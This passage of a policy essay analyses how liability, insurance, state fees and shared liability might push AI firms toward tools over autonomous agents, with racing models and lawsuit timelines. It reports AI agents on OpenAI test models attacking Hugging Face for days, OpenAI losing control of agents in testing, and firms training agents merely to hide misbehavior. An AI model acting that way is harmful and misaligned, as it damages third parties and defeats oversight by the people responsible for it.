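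The scheme also works only if small accidents happen. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he suggests estimating it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. Under that method, a company would pay the full N in any year with at least one small accident and nothing in a year without one. If such accidents occurred in only one year in four, the expected punitive damages would fall to $11.5 billion a year, too little to change the firm's choice. Courts could correct for this by using the forecast instead, but the company would then owe $184 billion in a year with an accident. Under either method, the company would pay nothing for a disaster that no smaller accident precedes.

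Weil acknowledges that preventing small accidents would not reduce punitive damages unless the company eliminated them all. This gives companies a dangerous incentive to train their agents to avoid any misbehavior that victims would notice, without fixing the underlying fault, or to conceal break-ins. The weight on EP helps only if the court knows which precautions reduce both risks.

Weil would let companies reduce N by buying insurance. He told AXRP that coverage seemed to max out at around $10 billion. But if a company could prove it had $100 billion of coverage, he said, only disasters above that amount should count toward N.

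### Compulsory insurance

An insurer charges for the risk of a disaster every year, even when none happens. A judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because it would lose everything it owned in the $5 trillion disaster even if an insurer paid some of the damages. The premium would protect the victims but not the owners, so the law would have to require the firm to buy cover.

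Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if firms were already taking too little care and insurers make them more careful to a greater extent than the cover makes them careless. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has a stake in the subject, although he says he completed the research before joining and without its money.

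Trout expects insurers to do the most good where a few large companies could cause rare disasters that harm outsiders. An insurer with billions at stake on a handful of clients can afford to inspect each one closely. It also helps if one insurer has the whole market, because competitors could otherwise copy its safety research or poach the clients it had made safer. But a monopoly works badly under negligence, because courts often judge care by industry practice and the insurer could hold down claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Strict liability removes this incentive. Trout also prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, since mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety.

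A mandate could easily fail to meet these conditions. If the law required many AI companies to carry $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through pure captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent). Trout would instead require only the most advanced developers to carry cover, of about $2 billion or more, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He would bar pure captives and weakly rated insurers from providing this cover.

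Nobody sells such a policy now. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects that they would not offer much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage AI companies to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint pool if the companies refuse. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani co-founded AIUC, so the two proposals are not independent.

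A $2 billion policy at 10% would cost the firm in the example $200 million a year. The insurer's inspectors might make the agent considerably safer, but the premium is far below the missing $14 billion. To pay that much in premiums at 10%, the firm would need $140 billion of cover. If the insurer charged only for the true 1% risk, the firm would need $1.4 trillion.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the main precedent for Trout's plan. American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability, made insurance compulsory and promised government money for larger accidents. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium.

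The pool seems to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from the pool's premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

The industry also polices itself. Utilities that belong to its mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) illustrates the institute's power with the case of a utility that ignored its warnings. The institute shared the warnings with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since become less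 than a tenth as common, although federal licensing and inspection must account for much of the decline.

The part of this history most relevant to graded liability is the utilities' initial refusal to build reactors, which is evidence that companies will stay away from a dangerous technology if they cannot insure it. But Congress wanted nuclear power, so it removed the obstacle. Insurance then helped make reactors safer and also helped get them built.

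Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with strict but limited liability that falls only on the developer. He says the limit should be well above what developers could pay themselves, but doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make them more careful. He writes that it would "simply lower activity levels". Trout considers this a drawback of a higher limit, but Aguirre would consider it a benefit. Developers have grown much richer since 2024. If the law limited the example firm's liability to $200 billion and an insurer covered all of it at a fair price, the agent's expected cost would fall from $4 billion a year to $2 billion.

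### Cyber insurance and the new AI exclusions

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance is a better guide to insuring AI than nuclear insurance is. For years companies hid most cyberattacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They based most premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Some lawyers whom insurers hired after an attack discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the report.

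Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to be able to handle self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count. They are much less hopeful about AI agents, because outsiders may never learn of an incident and nobody has established which safeguards work best. So insurers may be best at pricing the narrow systems that Aguirre would leave in the lighter liability tier.

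Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections. The business is also profitable, with claims taking only 32% of premiums even in 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Profit shows that insurers charged enough across the market as a whole, but they could have done so without making any customer safer.

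Trout argues, correctly, that even crude premiums would discourage risky activity, because they rise with the size of a company's business. But a premium based on revenue would also rise for a successful maker of tools. To widen the gap in premiums between agents and tools, an insurer would have to charge for autonomy directly. It could check, for example, whether a system can spend money or run code without a person's approval, and how long it works between reviews. The kind of scanning that cyber insurers already do might make such checks practical.

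Many American insurers are excluding AI systems altogether instead of grading them by their autonomy. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the broadest exclusion applies to injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can produce content such as text, images or code. A business with this exclusion loses cover for both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that runs its accounts, so it has no new reason to prefer the chatbot.

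By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. In July, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cautioned that it might not become clear how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit cover for AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

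Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. Insurers also have a poor record of pricing dangers they have not considered. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, after which the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout thinks insurers price catastrophes fairly well once they know they are covering them, so he recommends exercises that make them work through possible AI disasters.

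Even large developers struggle to get enough insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

But more insurance would not necessarily favor tools. A business that is afraid to let an agent pay its invoices might agree if an insurer covered the mistakes. Startups such as AIUC are trying to win over these hesitant customers. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build an AI insurance market to speed up adoption. Ordinary cover of this kind could add more to the profit from agents than a $2 billion catastrophe policy would add to their cost.

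### A fee to the state

The government can cover a larger disaster than any insurer can, and it would probably have to help the victims anyway. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge developers for this coverage in advance. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee based on the expected harm, and the government would cover the damages if a disaster happened.

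The agent's fee in the example would be $50 billion a year, so the firm would build the tool. This works without a lawsuit or a small accident happening first. The fee could include the risk of human extinction, even though the government could never pay out for it. The fee would then be a tax on risk, like a pollution tax.

The difficult part is estimating the probability. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts then earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say the yearly risk is above 1%, but the group predicted that only 15% would, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so an honest answer offers the best chance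 of a bonus if most of the other experts are honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees low. Trout suggests setting each developer's fee without using that developer's answers, fining collusion heavily, and rewarding whistleblowers.

Even if these precautions make the experts honest, their estimates can still be wrong. In the example, the fee changes the firm's choice only if the experts put the yearly risk above 0.36%. If they put it below 0.08%, the fee would be less than the $4 billion a year the firm already expected to lose, and the program would subsidize the agent because the government would now pay the damages.

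As originally proposed, Trout's fee would also do little to favor tools. He recommends basing it on the computation used for training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a company would owe the same amount whether it sold a model as a tool or as an agent. He similarly criticizes the fees that the government charged nuclear operators, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave them no reason to run it more safely. The survey could fix this with separate questions about the risk from a model that acts alone and from one that only gives advice. The government would then have to charge for how companies use a model as well as for training it, and check that a company paying the lower rate was not running agents internally.

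The fees could also pay for safety research. Trout favors a formula that gives more public money to projects with many backers. If four companies each gave a project $1 million, the government would raise the total to $16 million. If one company gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. Companies would therefore have a reason to support research that also helps their rivals, though much of that research would probably make agents safer instead of replacing them with tools.

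### Making AI firms cover one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI company caused a disaster and could not pay all the damages, the other leading AI companies would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on a system in the American states, where surviving insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman hopes the companies would then watch one another, share safety tools and agree to outside audits.

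Suppose five firms like the one in the example each have $400 billion. A $5 trillion disaster at any one of them would now bankrupt all five, and the victims would receive $2 trillion instead of $400 billion. Each firm would therefore lose an expected $4 billion a year for every firm that built an agent, including itself. The table shows yearly profits after these losses, assuming one firm's choice does not affect the others' sales.

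| What the firms build | Profit of each agent builder | Profit of each tool builder |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents | $10 billion | none |
| Four agents, one tool | $14 billion | −$4 billion |
| One agent, four tools | $26 billion | $8 billion |
| Five tools | none | $12 billion |

All five firms would do better if they all built tools than if they all built agents, but each would still make $14 billion more by building an agent, whatever the others did. The rule adds the same amount to a tool builder's costs as to an agent builder's, so the gap stays at $4 billion. If only one firm switched to a tool, it would lose money, because it would still be paying for its rivals' agents.

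Grading the shares by autonomy would help. If tool builders paid nothing, one of the five firms would switch to tools, because it would earn $12 billion instead of $10 billion. The other four would then earn $14 billion each and keep their agents.

The firms could also agree to switch to tools together, although an agreement among competitors not to sell a product would raise antitrust problems. Friedman suggests a legal exemption for cooperation on safety. But if all five kept selling agents and spent $5 billion a year on the safeguards that cut the risk to 0.1%, each would earn $23 billion, almost twice what it would earn from tools. A single firm with $400 billion at stake would not buy those safeguards just to protect itself. Shared liability could therefore make agents much safer, but it would give the firms little reason to stop building them.

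Covering a rival's damages could also make the rival less careful. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has. He also considers an earlier trigger, because the failure of a leading company might interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. But this would weaken the incentive. If the others paid for all damages above $100 billion, the builder's expected cost from the agent would fall from $4 billion a year to $1 billion, unless the builder had to repay them later.

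## Why a race for first place weakens liability

In the running example, the agent earns a firm $18 billion more a year than the tool, whatever other firms build. But if the leading firm will eventually take most of the market, a firm that switches to tools also gives up its chance of becoming the leader. In *The limits of liability*, even Weil (2024), who wants liability at the center of AI policy, lists winner-take-all races among the market failures that liability may not fully correct.

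### A prize for being first

Suppose the winner will gain $1 trillion, and each year of building agents instead of tools raises a firm's chance of winning by four percentage points. That makes the agent worth another $40 billion a year. Liability now has to exceed $58 billion a year, instead of $18 billion, for the firm to choose the tool. The full $50 billion is no longer enough, even if the government collects it in advance as a fee.

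The firms as a group gain nothing by building agents to win the prize, because one of them will win it whatever they build. Under full liability, each would earn $12 billion a year if they all built tools and lose an average of $20 billion a year if they all built agents. But any one firm could gain $8 billion a year by building an agent.

Liability makes agents more expensive without reducing the reward for being first. If every firm's costs rise equally, the firm that gets ahead still wins the same market. Trout similarly argues that an insurance premium that exactly matches the risk leaves a firm with the same trade-off between speed and safety as before, so it does not reduce the advantage of moving first.

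The prize gives owners more to lose in a disaster, but the added expected loss is small compared with the gain from racing. A one-third chance of winning $1 trillion is worth about $333 billion, so a 1% yearly risk of losing it costs about $3.3 billion a year. The firm gains $40 billion a year by staying in the race.

Some firms may be racing to survive. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt from poor profits or from an accident. If poor profits are the main threat, the company spends even less on safety than it would because of its limited assets alone. If accidents are the main threat, it may spend more than is efficient. Trout thinks many AI startups worry more about falling behind than about accidents, since investors may abandon a company that stops growing.

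He adds that industry leaders seem to believe the winner of the race will decide humanity's future, and that they will act on this belief whether or not it is true. Damages would probably have little effect on an executive who thinks a reckless rival would otherwise win.

### A model with three labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of the problem. In the model, developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first weakens their reasons to be safe. Gan (2026) builds on that work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and tries to measure how much of the racing comes from the contest itself.

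Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Slower development gives safety research more time, but the labs also run dangerous systems for more months. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

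If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a racing lab it is

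Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points and the contest for 7.5. The remaining 0.5 points arise because each lab ignores the losses that its own research may impose on the other two.

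Under a common rule, all three labs would adopt the research share that maximized their joint value. They would always finish together, so speed would not affect who won, and the hurdle would be only 0.25%. The table shows what happens with the race at full strength and when Gan removes one or both of the forces behind it.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
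|---|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the losses it may impose on the others | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for finishing dates to the 3.1% share.)

The contest accounts for more of the difference between racing and the common rule when Gan removes it first. Removing it first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the whole reduction. If each lab already counts the losses to the others, removing the contest cuts the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the whole reduction. The order matters because the forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including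 the prize.

Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous world, in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| Contest's share of the reduction | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumes the 18-month figure and the 75% risk, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize is half of the industry's value.

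Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth. Gan chooses the value that makes racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, the share he assumed at the start. This choice attributes to the contest whatever impatience and the neglected losses cannot explain, and Gan acknowledges that it largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. The model calculates the 69 months and the lower risk under a common rule, but both results depend on the same assumptions.

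The method fails for some inputs. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of a month's lead makes 50% research a stable choice. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the neglected losses alone would then push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. He thinks the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but if it were that low, labs would race even without a prize.

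The model's results also depend heavily on how strong the contest is. If a month's lead matters half as much, racing labs spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research, take 29 months, and have a 49% chance of catastrophe. So the model gives better support for the claim that a contest can greatly speed up development than for any particular estimate of how much it is doing so.

### Adding liability to the model

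Gan's model has no liability in it. The following rough calculation adds it and does not come from his paper.

In the model, each lab already loses everything it owns in a catastrophe. A court could take nothing more, so even with the prospect of damages afterward, the labs would still finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. To slow them down, the law would have to charge them for the risk in advance, through an insurance premium or a fee.

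Suppose a lab has a stake worth S and pays a fee based on the harm D that a catastrophe would do to others. It then treats the hazard from its own research as 1 + D/S times as costly as before, and its hurdle becomes

(Nr + κ(N − 1)π) ÷ (1 + D/S).

The fee divides the whole hurdle, but the prize is still there in the numerator. For a lab with a $400 billion stake, the effects are as follows:

- A fee based on $0.8 trillion of harm, the value of the other two labs, lowers the hurdle to 2.75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 33%.
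- A fee based on $4 trillion lowers the hurdle to 0.75%, as if speed did not affect who won. The chance falls to 12%.
- A fee based on $12.8 trillion lowers the hurdle to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. The chance falls to 6%.

Without the contest, a fee based on $0.8 trillion would be enough to match the common rule. The contest makes the necessary fee 16 times as large. In Gan's less dangerous world, where he fits a weaker contest, the fee would have to be based on about $2.4 trillion.

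This case is more encouraging for liability than the earlier example with a $1 trillion prize. A fee based on the full $5 trillion of harm would slow the labs slightly more than removing the contest would, and reduce the chance of catastrophe to just under 12%. But if the officials who set the fee recognized only a tenth of the harm, the chance of catastrophe would be between 33% and 49%. The calculation leaves out the effect of the fees on the value of the labs, and it assumes that the officials can tell how much hazard each lab's research adds.

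### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments President Trump called morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

As Gan explains, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

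In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could make development safer, but the labs would use part of the improvement to go faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%.

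According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Gan expects a binding accord would still leave each lab free to choose its own speed. It could also affect negligence suits, because courts often judge care by industry custom. A company that had passed all four layers of checks would have a good defense, however fast it was moving.

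### How people behave in a race

The models assume that firms weigh risks and rewards correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants who were matched in pairs and chose each round whether to develop a technology safely or unsafely.

A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned a larger immediate payment. But each unsafe choice raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. Depending on the group, someone who always chose the unsafe option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

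The size of the risk made little difference. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. After the first round, neither group differed significantly from the 10% group once the analysis accounted for how the race was going. A separate measure of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

Players responded much more to their rivals. If the rival had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing it rose by 83% to 90%, depending on the statistical model. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26%. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players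 who had just made an unsafe choice, the effect weakened or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses of rivals and race position in advance.

The setback resembles liability because it falls on the person who takes the risk, so the result suggests that a larger penalty may not make racers more careful. But the participants were playing a short game, while a company has lawyers, insurers and months to think. The experiment is better evidence that one firm's recklessness can spread to others. If so, liability that restrained the most reckless firm would also make its rivals safer.

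### Rivals beyond the reach of the courts

A country's liability law may not restrain developers based elsewhere. Weil warns that strong liability in one country could push AI development into countries with weaker rules. Victims could still sue a foreign developer, but they might be unable to collect if it had few assets in their country. Weil suggests treaties under which each country's courts would enforce the other's judgments. Governments are also hard to deter, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than about damages. A lab that a government had taken over might therefore ignore liability almost completely.

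Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much one unrestrained rival matters. If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's slow pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A law that bound two of the labs should lower the risk further, but the third lab would have a good chance of winning the prize.

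Open-weight models are especially hard to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. If a developer with no American assets published a capable model and an American company turned it into an agent, Aguirre's rule would apply to a cloud company that hosted the agent, which would have assets a court could seize. But the rule exempts end users, and it is unclear whether a business that ran the agent on its own computers would count as a host or a user. An American developer would then bear a cost that its foreign competitor escaped.

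On the other hand, open models make first place less valuable. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases come later and omit some of what the lab learned, so the leader keeps some advantage. But if customers can soon download a model nearly as good for free, the leader will find it harder to take most of the market. So although foreign open-weight developers make liability easier to escape, they also weaken one of the main reasons to resist it.

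### Why firms might hold back anyway

The AI market does not look winner-take-all so far. Figures Trout gave in 2025 implied that OpenAI had about twice Anthropic's annual revenue. By July 2026 Anthropic was earning considerably more than OpenAI. If a lead can disappear that quickly, being first is worth less than it is in the racing models. Executives may reply that the real prize is still to come, and that belief will influence their decisions even if it is wrong.

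Liability could also reduce the number of competitors, as the Texas bond requirement did among small oil producers. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lengthens the race from 18 months to about 28 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. The two remaining labs race less hard because each has fewer rivals to overtake.

Liability that applies to every firm in a country is also a kind of common rule, and some AI executives may want such a rule. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement was very hard to make enforceable. With a liability law, there would at least be courts to enforce it.

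Such a law would set a similar price for hazard across firms, though those with fewer assets would have less to lose, but it would leave each firm to choose its own speed. Whether firms slow down together depends on how they react to one another. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so a lab that speeds up never provokes a response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms face a growing risk of disaster if they get ahead of it.

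In this model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Safety research proceeds at a fraction g of the fastest possible development speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both all-out racing and restraint are stable, because each firm does best by matching its rival. Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable but all-out racing is not.

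Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. Liability is meant to achieve this, provided the law charges firms before a disaster. The charge might be smaller than the whole prize, since it would only need to make restraint the better choice for a firm whose rivals would respond if it stopped holding back.

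With the $1 trillion prize, whether a firm returns to agents can depend on how quickly its rivals respond. Suppose every firm has switched to tools under a full $50 billion yearly charge, and one considers going back. If its rivals never responded, it would gain $58 billion in the first year, more than the charge. If they followed after three months and stopped it from extending its lead, it would gain only $28 billion ($18 billion in extra profit and $10 billion from a better chance at the prize), so it would stay with the tool. The full charge is enough if rivals respond within about ten months. If the firm gives the charge only half its proper weight, they have to respond within about two.

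Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a firm can build up a lasting lead before its rivals react. A firm that sells tools while using an agent for its own research would be hiding this kind of progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the time that new capabilities stay hidden.

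## Delay between harm and judgment

Even when a lawsuit succeeds, the firm pays long after the harm. Someone has to notice the harm and trace it to an AI system, and then the courts have to hear the evidence and any appeals. The delay makes damages cheaper for the firm in today's money. It also leaves everyone unsure what the law requires, because judges work out the details of tort law one case at a time. Interest on the damages could make up for the lost value but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, which is probably the larger problem.

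### The price of a seven-year wait

A firm that can earn 10% a year on its money can set aside $51 today to pay $100 of damages in seven years, roughly the average length of litigation over medical devices. In the running example, that delay would cut the agent's expected liability from $50 billion a year to $25.7 billion. That still exceeds the agent's extra profit of $18 billion, so a firm that could pay in full and judged the risk correctly would build the tool. The table shows the expected liability for other delays and discount rates.

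| Years from harm to payment | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $43.2 billion | $37.6 billion | $28.9 billion |
| 7 | $35.5 billion | $25.7 billion | $14.0 billion |
| 11 | $29.2 billion | $17.5 billion | $6.7 billion |

A startup whose investors expect a 20% annual return would build the agent if it would not have to pay for harm until seven years later. A shorter delay can be enough if other problems have already weakened the deterrent. For example, a firm that discounted at 10% a year and gave the disaster half its proper weight would build the agent if payment took more than about three and a half years.

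Only the time between the harm and the payment matters here. If a firm plans to sell an agent in three years, the profit and the possible harm are both further away, so discounting shrinks them equally.

Prejudgment interest, which a court adds to an award for the years before the judgment, can offset the delay. If it compounds at the firm's discount rate, the firm saves nothing by waiting. American rules vary and are often less generous. In California, for example, a jury can add interest to damages for lost property, ordinarily at 7% a year without compounding. Over seven years, that would bring the expected liability back to about $38 billion. A legislature that adopted graded liability could require compound interest at a commercial rate, which would be one of the easiest improvements to the scheme.

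Interest has no effect when the damages already exceed what the firm can pay. But delay may save such a firm less than the table suggests. If its value grows by 10% a year while the case continues, it has more to lose at the end, which cancels the discount. Its share price would also fall as soon as investors learned of the disaster, so executives paid in shares would lose money before the verdict.

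### Lawsuits and model releases

The table gives the latest step in each of five lawsuits. The last column lists some of the products that AI developers released between the harm and that step.

| Case | Harm | Filed | Main ruling | Outcome or status | Released in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | June 2025: design and warning claims can go to a jury | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025; trial judge upheld it in February 2026 | Tesla's driver assistance for city streets (2020) and robotaxi service (2025) |
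| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025: most claims can proceed | Settled, January 2026 | Claude's ability to operate a computer (October 2024), Claude Code (February 2025) |
| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | None in 2025 | OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025; later status unclear | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| LASST v. OpenAI | July 2026 | September 2026 | None reported | Pending | Dots, autonomous agents in ChatGPT (October 2026) |
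| California v. OpenAI | July 2026 | November 2026 | None reported | Pending | Dots |

The verdict in the Tesla case came more than six years after the crash. The cases against chatbot makers have moved faster. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI eight months after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Seven months later, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties settled ten months before the scheduled trial.

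Before his suicide at 16, Adam Raine had confided in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. When his parents sued OpenAI four months after his death, the company had made GPT-5 the default.

The two most recent suits concern agents. In July 2026, agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to California's complaint, as summarized in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), hundreds of agents took part and the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

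The legal nonprofit LASST sued first, alleging that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California has also sued, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing.

### Why precedents form slowly

A jury's verdict binds only the parties. A trial judge's ruling may persuade other judges, but they don't have to follow it. Binding precedent usually requires an appeal, and a settlement ends the case before an appeal can be decided. Because Garcia settled, no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning, so the next company can still argue that its chatbot is not a product.

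A company that expects many similar suits can also choose which ones to settle. It can pay generously in the cases it would probably lose and appeal those in which the plaintiff has weak facts or is unsympathetic. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage of repeat defendants in 1974. A grieving parent has one case and little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future plaintiffs. Paying the settlement still deters the company to some extent, but confidential terms prevent other firms and their insurers from learning the amount.

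American law also develops separately in each state. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, but each state filed its own, so the eight courts could answer the same question differently.

By the time a court sets a precedent, the product may have changed. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The first argument does not apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver. Similarly, a ruling on how GPT-4o should have responded to a suicidal teenager would do little to settle whether an agent should need permission to run code on a company's servers.

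Rulings on broader questions, such as whether software counts as a product, last longer. Strict liability would help because a court would not have to decide whether each model's safeguards had been reasonable. Once an appeals court had placed one general-purpose agent in the strict tier, it would be hard to argue that a more capable successor belonged in another tier.

Delay could even make strict liability less likely if the decision were left to judges, because they reserve it for uncommon activities and agents may be ordinary office software by then. A firm that sold the agent in the example for seven years would also have earned an extra $126 billion, and its customers might strongly oppose a rule that took the product away.

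### Acting before a judgment

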